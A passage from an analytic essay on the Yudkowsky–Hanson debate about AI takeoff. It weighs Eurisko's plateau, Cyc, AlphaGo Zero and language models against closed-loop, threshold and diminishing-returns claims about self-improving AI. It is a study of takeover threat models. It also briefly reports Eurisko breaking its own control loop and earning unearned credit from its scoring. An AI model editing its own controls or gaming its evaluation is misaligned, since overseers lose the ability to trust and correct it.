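Hanson pressed him on what recursion meant, since factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth speeding up. Yudkowsky's fullest answers are in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from the debate. He agreed that most AIs would not take off, and said the important question was whether a loop was strong and lasting. He compared both Engelbart and Eurisko to an investor whose bonds pay little interest. Each had used some ability to gain a little more, but not enough to keep gaining.

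He also wrote there that if returns were "sublinear", the version with feedback would be slower than the original. This is wrong for simple cases such as the square root, where progress grows with the square root of time without feedback and roughly with the square of time with feedback. The mistake matters because he was using diminishing returns to explain why some systems stall. Diminishing returns can slow a system, but they produce a true plateau only if they fall to zero.

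The same discussion contains a more useful idea, measuring a loop by interfering with it. Yudkowsky's example was Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain earlier chips. He asked how much Intel would slow down if it had to use ten-year-old computers, and guessed not by much. A reader named Jed, who had worked there, replied that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power, because the engineers relied on simulations at every stage. Yudkowsky said he had no idea they relied so heavily on simulating their chips.

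Yudkowsky had misjudged the strength of a loop in a working company whose staff could correct him, and he had much less information when he judged Eurisko's loop to be weak. The Intel test would suit Eurisko well, since an experimenter could let one copy keep revising its metaheuristics and freeze them in another. The recursion contributed little if both copies found new heuristics at the same rate. If the frozen copy fell far behind, the loop was stronger than Yudkowsky thought, even if it eventually slowed down.

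### Weak ability or too few opportunities?

Yudkowsky's two reasons for the plateau have different consequences. If Eurisko was too weak, a better searcher starting from the same program would have found improvements that Eurisko missed. If Eurisko had used up its opportunities, a better searcher would also have found little.

There is some evidence for both explanations. In Traveller, the supply of opportunities clearly mattered, because changing the rules was enough to restart progress. Weak ability better explains why Eurisko's edits to programs so often broke them, since a programmer who understood the code could have changed it safely.

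Yudkowsky's remark that Lenat couldn't push the program any further counts against Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. Lenat had human insight, and if the program stalled despite his regular reviews, it probably had few good changes left to find, at least of the kind that pruning could help it find. Yudkowsky could reply that Lenat judged the program's ideas more than he supplied new ones. That fits Lenat's description of his morning reviews, but if so, nobody had tested what a person's insight could have added.

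### Does "insight" explain the plateau?

Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His main example is calculus, which made many physics problems far easier. He also imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers. They accumulate special cases until these cover almost everything they meet, so they never evolve general addition, which would make the special cases unnecessary.

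By this definition, Eurisko did have some insights. Its rule about near-extreme values helped with almost every feature of a ship, and its rule against replacing AND with OR prevented a class of bad edits. Hanson commented that insights vary enormously in scope, with probably many narrow ones and a few broad ones. In these terms, Eurisko found narrow insights but lacked broad ones, and the two differ in degree.

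Yudkowsky also meant something stricter, which was understanding what makes an idea good apart from any particular example of it. Eurisko probably did lack this, since it settled on the AND/OR rule by trial and error, which did not require knowing why the edit was a mistake.

Lack of insight can explain Eurisko's plateau only if there is a test for insight other than whether the system keeps improving. The definition provides one, since an experimenter could measure how much work a set of new problems takes before and after the system acquires a piece of knowledge. Neither Lenat nor Yudkowsky reported such a measurement for Eurisko, so in 2008 "insight" was mostly a name for something that people could do and Eurisko apparently could not. The explanation still had some content, because it implied that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving.

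A later commenter on the November post rejected the idea altogether, arguing that all insights eventually "bottom out" as Eurisko did and that neither people nor computers have a magical ingredient that prevents this. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the point when he wrote that one insight often leads to another, but that nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, and then three times. The objection is less convincing as an account of human history, because people have kept finding new insights after old ones ran out.

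However, they have often done so by moving to new subjects. A reader of the December post argued that knowledge feeds on itself only when it spreads to new fields, and that returns within a single field shrink steadily. Eurisko's history in Traveller fits this argument well. The argument is also a problem for Yudkowsky's larger case, because an AI that works only on improving itself might be in the same position as Eurisko with a fixed set of rules. His best answer is that designing minds is a broad enough subject to keep yielding new insights, but Eurisko provides no evidence for that.

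The source of insight is also unclear. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* argued that it comes from long effort, and that the person who understands how to build an AI will probably have 10,000 failed programs on disk. If that is right, insight comes partly from accumulated experience, and Eurisko may have stalled because it had so little to draw on. Yudkowsky's explanation would then be close to Lenat's own, which Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored.

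## Why did Lenat and Hanson blame missing knowledge?

Lenat's own explanation was that Eurisko had too little knowledge to learn from. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that announced his next project, describes two obstacles to building large programs. The programs were brittle, failing in situations their builders had not foreseen, and people had to spend years entering the knowledge the programs needed. Machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding offered possible solutions, but the three researchers had concluded that none could scale up without a large base of knowledge about the real world. They support this conclusion by citing work including Lenat and Brown's paper on why AM and Eurisko appeared to work.

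### Knowing more in order to learn more

Their main claim is that "the more we know, the more we can learn". They draw on an observation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that people seldom learn anything wholly new. People usually find the nearest thing they already know and note the differences, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. Similarly, programmers adding rules to an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement, often copied an existing rule and edited it because this was faster than starting from scratch. The closest match may not be very close in a system with a couple of hundred rules, but a programmer working on a much larger system is more likely to find a rule that needs only small changes.

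Lenat wanted the program to do both the finding and the editing. One example was an analogy between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the program had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, but no medical equivalent, it could propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. Eurisko had also made new rules by editing old ones, but it began its mathematics run with only about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics. If Lenat was right, it had too little to edit, and most of what it needed was too different from anything it had.

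In a later paper, also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) wrote, "Learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". The difficulty was circular, because a program needs knowledge to read and needs to read to gain knowledge quickly. In one of his examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. A reader who knows something about police and demonstrators sees this at once. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together would not resolve such cases.

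Lenat's solution was to enter a million facts by hand. He hoped these would form a "critical mass" so that the program could begin to read and learn for itself in the mid-1990s. He and Mary Shepherd started in 1984, and he recalled that they knew they had little chance of success.

Lenat was describing a feedback loop, although he wrote no equation for it. Suppose a program knows K facts, people add h facts a year, and the program learns more by itself at a rate proportional to what it already knows. Then dK/dt = h + rK, where r is the number of new facts that each known fact yields in a year. People add most of the new facts until K reaches h/r, and the program adds most of them after that. A million facts in eleven years is about 90,000 a year, so r would have to be about 0.09 for the program to start adding facts faster than people at a million. Lenat's argument does not determine r, and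 a high value would make knowledge grow very quickly once the program could read. His diagnosis is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, as long as the machine first acquires a large stock of knowledge.

By 1993 Lenat was blaming missing knowledge more bluntly. He and R. V. Guha, another Cyc researcher, wrote that their central assumption concerned "Content being the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". They thought researchers could get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation.

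This lesson led to the Cyc project. By 1995 its staff had spent about a hundred person-years entering roughly a million statements such as "You have to be awake to eat", which encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. Cyc eventually held about 30 million statements, after some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, but it never became able to learn mainly by itself.

### Does the diagnosis fit Eurisko?

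Lenat's change of mind about representation complicates the idea that Eurisko taught him to put content first. Soon after his work on the program, he concluded that a suitable representation mattered even more than new heuristics. Ten years later he counted representation, the "R" in "AIR", among the things researchers spent too much time on. He may have been right to change his mind, but the later view came from building Cyc as well as from watching Eurisko.

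Cyc also shows how hard it is to separate content from representation. Its first language, like Eurisko's, used records with slots, which made it awkward to express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something. Lenat's team moved to an extended form of predicate logic. They discovered the problem by entering facts, which fits the claim that content should come first, but they had to change the representation to solve it.

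The best evidence for Lenat's diagnosis is that Eurisko made progress again when it was given new information, such as the changed rules of Traveller. However, Lenat reports no experiment running the same program with many more concepts, so nobody knows how much further knowledge alone would have taken it. The diagnosis could also explain almost any failure. For example, when Eurisko broke its own control loop, one could blame the lack of a good method for editing programs or a lack of knowledge about programs.

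Cyc's totals are a rough test of whether knowledge speeds up learning. The first million statements took about a hundred person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. If the program had done a growing share of the work as it grew, output per person should have risen by much more than half. The figures are approximate and may include work other than entering facts, but they show no sign that Cyc was taking over the work from people.

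### "I Heart Cyc"

Hanson took up Lenat's diagnosis in his post "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December 2008. Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then started "wasting his life on Cyc". When Hanson asked what was wrong with Lenat's own theory, Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his earlier posts. Hanson took their main points to be that probabilistic methods work better than messy logics, that a mind should be able to generate specific knowledge from general principles, and that much hidden machinery lies behind the words people use. He doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of these points.

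Hanson argued that anyone who ranked Eurisko so highly should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people must enter knowledge by hand until a system can ask questions, read and learn for itself. He also concluded that researchers should build up a shared store of knowledge instead of starting every project from scratch. Hanson added that if architecture is overrated, a foom driven by better architecture is less plausible.

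Lenat's view deserves some weight because he knew Eurisko better than anyone. But he had not isolated the reason it stopped, and he could have misjudged it. Hanson's point is stronger as a complaint that Yudkowsky had dismissed a serious rival explanation without answering it.

Lenat's lesson counts against foom only if an AI cannot acquire knowledge quickly. If a better architecture allowed a machine to absorb a library in a day, the amount it had to know would hardly delay it. Knowledge looked slow and expensive to acquire because Cyc relied on people to enter it by hand.

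Hanson conceded that people had many complaints about Cyc, including its reliance on logic, its focus on answering questions instead of acting, and its secrecy. But he thought its knowledge base had no rival in size, scope and integration. Even if other architectures worked better, he expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into their own formats. He did not think Cyc was close to human-level AI, because it contained only a small fraction of common sense.

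### When does information count as knowledge?

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing an AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he considered the rest "fake knowledge" that looked meaningful only because people could read the labels.

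Hanson replied that people would fail the test too, because conversation is a kind of action, and someone who heard and spoke only random symbols could no longer converse, however much they knew. Another commenter argued that a large enough set of statements could determine what its own symbols mean. If random symbols replace the nouns in "The cat is on the mat", the sentence could be about a dog on a sofa. But statements about the shape of the animal's pupils would rule out dogs, and enough other statements might leave only one interpretation.

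Yudkowsky then compared Cyc to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, by his figure, and their brains are built much like human brains. A trainer could teach one to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody could explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky thought a chimpanzee's cognitive architecture was vastly more sophisticated than Cyc's, so he saw no reason to think Cyc understood such a sentence either.

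The comparison shows that a mind needs suitable machinery to use a fact, but not that the machinery is what's scarce. Hanson answered that computers already did many things that no one could train a chimpanzee to do, so researchers should pursue whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones. He wasn't sure whether answering encyclopedia questions was that ability, writing, "Surely we just don't know, right?"

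A commenter named Marcello made the most precise objection. Hanson had said that researchers had to collect what knowledge they could, without knowing which parts they would need, because nobody knew exactly how to build a machine that learns like a baby. Marcello doubted that information counted as knowledge apart from a mind that could use it. He compared Cyc's statements to a dollar bill on an island whose people have never seen one. The bill isn't money there because nobody trades it for things they value, and he argued that a string of symbols likewise isn't knowledge unless some agent can use it to get more of what it wants. Programmers could consult hundreds of books of problems for the board game Go, which could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur, yet by his account nobody had written a program that played at that level. He concluded that obtaining the information was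 the easy part, and that an architecture was simply a way of processing it.

Hanson replied that anyone who hoped to build AIs that could read human writing had even more reason to hope for AIs that could use Cyc, because Cyc was more structured and easier to parse. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could read ordinary text, which turned Lenat's general diagnosis into a testable prediction.

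Another reader thought that events had already contradicted Hanson, because serious independent AI projects would have imported Cyc if its contents were so valuable, and none seemed to have done so. Someone else replied that perhaps no project had got far enough to need them. A third commenter observed that Google had copied the internet and scanned a large share of all published books, but had shown little interest in Cyc.

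Two days later Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the lack of imports. Two AIs that learn about apples separately will store what they learn in different internal forms, even if they run the same code, so one cannot simply copy the other's thoughts. Most programmers therefore find it easier to give a new system raw examples and let it learn from scratch, and cheaper computing makes this easier still. He argued from this that one AI's improvements would tend to stay with it instead of spreading to rivals. His explanation also means that Lenat could be right that content was the bottleneck, while Cyc could still be the wrong way to supply it.

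### Language models learned from ordinary text

Progress did not come in the order Hanson expected. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, became able to use ordinary human writing without first using Cyc. They also interpret sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators, although they learned from the kind of word statistics that he thought would be no help. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models went much further in that direction than his remark suggests.

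Language models also weaken Yudkowsky's test with random symbols. They receive each word or part of a word as an arbitrary number. If someone swapped all the numbers consistently before training, the models would learn just as well, because they learn from the relations between the numbers. This supports the commenter who thought that enough relations could determine meaning. Yudkowsky could reply that learning meaning this way requires a far better learning method than anything in Cyc, and that the method is part of the architecture.

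But the success of language models also supports much of Lenat's thesis. They learn from what people have already written, and a model trained on a wide range of text can pick up a new task from a few examples. This is close to his idea that the more one knows, the more one can learn. He was wrong to think that people had to enter the first million facts in logical form before a program could start reading.

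One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scores the two men's predictions about fifteen years after their debate, made a similar point. The commenter said that the systems causing the most excitement rely heavily on imitating human experts, and so counted the importance of human content in Hanson's favor. Others objected that Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed he had expected custom engineering for many separate skills instead.

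The post's verdict on sharing knowledge between AIs is also disputed. The post counts it against Yudkowsky that researchers routinely adapt one neural network's internal representations for new tasks, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers each network adjusts as it learns. Commenters pointed out that averaging usually requires networks with a common starting point. Researchers cannot easily transfer knowledge between two language models with separate origins, though they can train one on text the other generates. Hanson was right that knowledge would move between systems, but most of it has moved as text or as copies of a whole network, which is closer to Yudkowsky's account of how projects would work.

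The comparison suggests that both explanations were partly right about Eurisko. Cyc had far more content than Eurisko and still did not take off, so a large stock of facts was not enough. Language models combined a large stock of knowledge with a general way of learning from it, which neither of Lenat's programs had. They also used vastly more computing power, so their success cannot show how much Eurisko's method of editing rules would have gained from broader knowledge.

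### Go programs learned without human games

Go programs met Marcello's challenge within a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of expert games and beat the best human players. As Marcello's argument implied, human knowledge of the game became useful to a program only after researchers found an architecture that could learn from it.

Yudkowsky said this confirmed his position in the debate. Hanson disagreed in *How Different AGI Software*, where he compared a Go program to a single product and human-level AI to a nation's economy. A small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve one product, but nations grow steadily because they combine many small innovations from many teams. He said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that some kinds of AI produced unusually large and general advances. A reader offered an example from Arimaa, another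 board game. The winning program had gained about 400 points in a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. A couple of changes had added about 80 points each, and many others had added much less. This fits Hanson's view of innovation, although it comes from a single program for a narrow task.

In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. It received no human games or hand-made features of the board, and it used one neural network where the earlier version had used two. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo to that point. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) emphasised that the program had improved by discarding centuries of Go knowledge. He understood Hanson to have argued that the need for such knowledge, and for components from many companies, would prevent rapid gains.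 He also pointed out that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without improving their own design.

He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can play against itself. This limits what we can conclude from the result about Lenat's thesis. AlphaGo Zero produced its own knowledge, because the rules of Go let it generate as many games as it needed and determine exactly who had won each one. No comparable simulator exists for most of the knowledge Cyc was meant to contain, such as how people behave at weddings or in supermarkets.

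AlphaGo Zero's result bears directly on Eurisko's work in Traveller, where the program also had exact rules and a simulator. It shows that a learner with both can improve a great deal without common sense or human examples. Eurisko's lack of knowledge about the wider world therefore doesn't explain well why it stopped finding new ideas in Traveller, though it could plausibly explain its difficulties in open-ended fields.

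Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools could be powerful. Computers already had superhuman methods for sorting lists and for linear regression, which fits straight lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and expected that most of the world's work would require complicated combinations of many of them. He argued that architecture matters much less in such systems than "lots of complex detail".

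This is a broader claim than the one in "I Heart Cyc", where Hanson said that mainly common-sense facts were missing. He had already moved toward the broader claim in 2010, when he compared minds to cities. Cities work well, he argued, because people have got many details right, and nobody can redesign them from a single grand theory. The broader claim is easier to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero, but it is further from Lenat's diagnosis of Eurisko.

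Hanson proposed testing it by looking at how complex the strongest and broadest systems are. The evidence from language models is mixed. Their basic design is simple compared with the range of things they can do, which favours Yudkowsky. But most of their ability lies in billions of weights learned from data, and those weights contain much complex detail. Hanson was right that broad ability needs such detail, though he wrongly expected that people would have to supply so much of it piece by piece.

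### How the two men revised their views

By 2011 Hanson was less confident about Cyc. He still cited Lenat's conclusion that content was the main obstacle, but acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content and did not learn fast. He wrote that Cyc might need more content, or that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". The concession was fair, but it made the thesis harder to test, because any large knowledge base that failed to learn might have the wrong content.

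Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He thought reality had turned out even more extreme than his side of the debate. He later said much the same about deep learning in general, adding that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to begin generalising and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power.

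The role of computing power makes this a less clear victory than he suggested. He had stressed insight in 2008, and the LessWrong post counts it against him that old methods achieved so much once researchers ran them on far larger machines. It also cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which sounds like Hanson's account. Commenters replied that the transformer, the design behind both models, was a simple and powerful idea, and that researchers could have made rapid progress on 2008 computers if they had known about it. The post slightly favors Hanson overall but accepts that others could reasonably weigh the evidence differently, partly because both men made few predictions that can be scored clearly.

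Yudkowsky concluded that if systems can become much more capable simply by growing, they might reach or pass human ability in some areas before they improve themselves, and might stay there for a while before any foom. This weakens his original case. In December 2008 he had described a similar path, in which researchers who only partly understood intelligence pushed an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability while it remained unable to redesign itself. He had called this possible but unlikely, and said it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened.

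## What can one program's plateau show about stronger systems?

Lenat, Hanson and Yudkowsky all used Eurisko to draw conclusions about systems that nobody had built yet. Whether that is reasonable depends on the conclusion. There are three different claims that someone might test against Eurisko, all about programs that can improve their own methods of improvement:

- The closed-loop claim is that any such program will take off.
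- The threshold claim is that such a program will take off if it starts above some level of ability, and stall if it starts below.
- The diminishing-returns claim is that every such program runs short of worthwhile improvements before it gets far beyond its makers, however able it is at the start.

The threshold claim allows for diminishing returns, since no physical machine can improve forever. Its supporters think a strong enough program would far surpass people before its returns became small. Yudkowsky held a version of this claim in 2008, as Good had in 1965.

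### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much one plateau should change anyone's mind. It multiplies the probability each claim seemed to have beforehand by the probability of a plateau like Eurisko's if that claim is true, then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

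| Claim | Probability before | Chance of the plateau if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Threshold | 40% | 90% | 36% | 48% |
| Diminishing returns | 40% | 95% | 38% | 50.7% |

The closed-loop claim loses most of its probability because it implies that Eurisko should have taken off. The 5% allows for errors in the record and for the possibility that Lenat stopped too soon. The other two claims both make a plateau likely, so the odds between them shift only from 1:1 to about 1.06:1. Eurisko is therefore strong evidence against the closed-loop claim, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson defended, but very weak evidence on what they disagreed about.

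Eurisko's plateau is weaker evidence against the closed-loop claim than it looks, because the program's loop was only partly closed. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, also raises the possibility that Eurisko was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. If Lenat unknowingly supplied the program's best ideas, the plateau is a poor test of what a closed loop can do. Raising the 5% to 30% to allow for this puts the closed-loop claim at 7.5% and the others at 45% and 47.5%.

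If ten more programs of similar ability to Eurisko stalled, their failures would add little to the evidence from Eurisko alone. If each result were independent of the rest, the ten failures would raise the odds in favour of diminishing returns to about 1.8 to 1. But the results are not independent, because if Eurisko stalled far below the threshold, the other programs were also below it and would stall for the same reason.

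A program as good as its designers at designing AI would be a much better test. Suppose such a program had a 30% chance of reaching a plateau if the threshold claim is true, and still a 95% chance if the diminishing-returns claim is true. A single plateau would then raise the odds in favor of diminishing returns from 1.06:1 to more than 3:1.

### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers had drawn a sceptical lesson from such failures before the 2008 debate. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) describes a widespread view in AI and cognitive science that no machine can improve itself without limit. People who hold this view call the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy".

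Critics of self-improving AI had half a century of disappointments to cite. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. Three years later, one of the workshop's organisers, John McCarthy, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which led to useful work on logic and planning but never learned in the general way he had intended. Later programs either learned from experience within an area people defined in advance, or were general but "learned" only when people programmed them. Hall writes that critics mention AM and Eurisko most often, which he finds ironic because they came closest to succeeding. He adds that genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, has the same ceiling on complexity as those two programs.

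He also gives two arguments that do not depend on the history of AI. The first is that many animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people do not undergo runaway self-improvement either. The second concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and makes the learner more likely to get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore have limited scope.

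Hall answers that these failures all involve brains and programs below a level he calls universality, at which a system could improve itself without limit. He thinks the scientific community has reached that level. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but the community replaces its theories and can try many biases until one fits. Evolution may be another example. Like AM, it searches by building on what it has already built, which enlarges the space it must search next. By that logic, he argues, it "should have run out of steam, like AM, with unicellular life". Since it did not, some technique must keep its search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it.

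Science shows that a process can keep improving its methods for centuries, which Eurisko's plateau might lead someone to doubt. But science may still have a limit. It has also gained people, money and instruments, whereas Eurisko had one computer and a part-time editor. It is hard to say how much science would have grown if its workforce had stayed the same size.

His answer also counts against a sudden local takeoff. He concluded that self-improvement without limit would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than people imagined. One of his reasons was that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That was a poor forecast, since programming was among the first skilled tasks that language models did well.

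In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson writes that sets of tools sometimes improve one another unusually fast, but that these "storms" usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. If he is right, plateaus are normal but have exceptions, and a single plateau gives little information about how rare the exceptions are.

### Logarithmic returns and other brakes

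One reader, Phil Goetz, argued that returns within a single field shrink steadily. He thought they were logarithmic, so people who keep trying to cure cancer or make faster chips need exponentially more resources to keep progress steady. He expected the same of an AI that keeps trying to improve itself.

Yudkowsky (2013) later set out this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* without accepting it. If w units of mental work produce an improvement of log(w), reinvesting that improvement gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, these come to 6.908 and 6.915. Later rounds add almost nothing, so the whole loop adds only about 0.1% to the original improvement. He called this an "intelligence fizzle".

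But the argument depends on what people are measuring. The chip industry counts progress in doublings of speed, and a doubling is a larger absolute gain each time. Let W be the total research done so far and S the speed of the chips, and suppose S = Wᵃ. The number of doublings then grows only with the logarithm of W, as Goetz says. Now suppose that computers do all the research, so that the amount done each year is proportional to their speed:

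dW/dt = Wᵃ

As with Yudkowsky's equation for feedback, growth is slower than exponential if a is below 1 and explosive if a is above 1. Logarithmic returns like those in chip-making are therefore compatible with either outcome, and predicting which one will occur requires an estimate of a.

Goetz also thought that two other things would probably slow a self-improving AI. First, it might discover goals besides becoming more intelligent and could spend much of its effort on them, just as human cultures developed aims that their founders could not have predicted. He conceded that this might matter little at first, when the AI would probably spend most of its effort on itself. Second, he thought that societies and programs grow until they are as complicated as they can manage, at which point their actions again have consequences they cannot foresee. Lenat's programs give some support to this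 second point, because AM's definitions grew in this way until small edits stopped making sense.

Goetz also objected to how Yudkowsky reached his conclusion. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematical model could predict the course of a takeoff, because real progress would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. Goetz replied that in that case Yudkowsky could not claim that a takeoff might last a day but not six months. A minimum growth rate would be enough to support such a claim, but Yudkowsky had not given one.

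Yudkowsky answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. Someone who cannot predict its exact path can still estimate the size of the small region it would have to pass through to hit Earth. He thought that progress at a speed people could follow was a similarly small target. The comparison works only if the possible speeds of AI progress are spread widely and are unrelated to human speeds. Goetz gave a reason to doubt this, at least early on. He argued that people would do most of the work of improving an AI until it became very intelligent, and that it would depend on the human economy for parts even after that.

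### Limits on self-improvement

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveys a long list of obstacles to recursive self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He wrote that recursively self-improving software had not been proven possible and that nobody had a working example. His definition was strict and required that such software not be subject to diminishing returns. Eurisko reached a plateau, so under this definition it cannot be an example of recursive self-improvement that stopped.

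Some of the limits Yampolskiy describes apply only to systems far beyond any that exist. The speed of light and the supply of matter and energy restrict what any computer can do. Some problems also have a best possible answer. Programs have solved checkers, for instance, so more intelligence would not improve their play. These limits mean that self-improvement must eventually stop, but Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from them. A machine that stopped at the physical limits would still seem superintelligent to us.

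Other obstacles could stop a system at any level:

- To judge a more intelligent successor, a system has to test abilities above its own. It may also have to compare a version that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.
- Small errors that do no harm at first can accumulate over many versions, until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.
- A system may become more complicated faster than it becomes better at understanding complicated things. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp.

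The Munchausen obstacle would arise if, for example, every rewrite made a program 10% more able but its code 20% harder to understand. Each rewrite would then be harder than the last. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* predicted a related problem, in which an AI's code would be short and already efficient, but its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections that it could not understand. This is a fair description of a neural network, and it suggests that a system could equal its designers without being able to understand its own workings.

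Eurisko had early forms of these troubles. Its scoring system gave H59 credit it had not earned, and the program had no usable description of about half its own functions. These details support the diminishing-returns claim better than the plateau alone does, because they identify causes that might also affect stronger systems. But a stronger system should also be better at testing and debugging. The claim depends on whether those skills improve faster than the problems grow, and Lenat's record is too thin to measure either.

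The formal arguments in the survey are less convincing. Yampolskiy outlines a proof by contradiction, in which a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of solving the problem, the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. But this treats anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do.

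He also reports a result by Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, about the information in a chain of self-improving programs. Running the first program produces all the later ones, so the first version and the number n are enough to specify the nth version. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for the millionth version, so the information in the programs grows very slowly. The proof applies to a system that receives nothing from outside, and it limits how much information a program contains, not how well it performs. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became stronger at Go than any person using only the rules and games against itself.

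### Where might a threshold lie?

People who expect stronger systems to take off reply that the failed systems all started far below their designers' ability. Lenat was a much better programmer than Eurisko and had already made the improvements he could see, so the program could add only what he had missed or had no patience to look for. A program as good as its designers could do their work at machine speed and in many copies. The threshold claim therefore predicts plateaus for programs like Eurisko, and its supporters did not have to revise it to explain them.

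The idea of a threshold is older than Eurisko. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a critical size would produce only machines simpler than themselves, but that above that size the process could "become explosive".

The best evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from human evolution. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that people can do far more than chimpanzees, despite having similar genes and brains. Hall makes the same comparison and adds one with Neanderthals. Their technology, by his account, hardly changed for 100,000 years, although their brains were about 10% larger than ours. Both comparisons suggest that a small change in a mind can lead to a large change in its results.

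Yudkowsky said the evidence pointed only "lightly" in this direction, because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for many separate adaptations to accumulate. Goetz's alternative explanation was that conditions happened to favour intelligence for a while. Only a species that had become intelligent could ask about its own rapid rise, so that rise may not reflect any general law. Human evolution is also a single case, so it is about as limited a guide as Eurisko.

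In a related argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, as Yampolskiy summarises it, an AI builds a slightly more capable AI, which builds another, until the chain reaches superintelligence. The argument requires that, above the threshold, each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Eurisko produced some useful heuristics, but they did not make it proportionately better at producing more. It would be a counterexample if this principle applied to every program. But Chalmers limited the principle to systems of a "certain class", in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, and Eurisko may not belong to that class.

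The threshold claim is testable only if its supporters say where the threshold is, because otherwise they could raise it after every failure. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky said an AI would have to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He expected this to happen at roughly the human level. Yampolskiy also guessed that the minimum was around human intelligence, but said it might be higher, because people can read their own DNA without understanding how it produces a mind.

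Eurisko was nowhere near any of these levels. The level needed for takeoff also affects how much warning people would get. Goetz pointed out that if takeoff requires an AI able to rewrite a textbook, the world might have years or decades of warning.

### When k starts above 1

The threshold and diminishing-returns claims can both be true, because a loop can start above the threshold and still fade. In the compiler example, the reinvestment factor k stayed constant. Suppose instead that k falls over time because the system makes the easiest improvements first. The first gain is 10, and k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round.

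| Round | k | Gain | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 48.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 69.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 76.4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 80.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 82.4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 83.2 |

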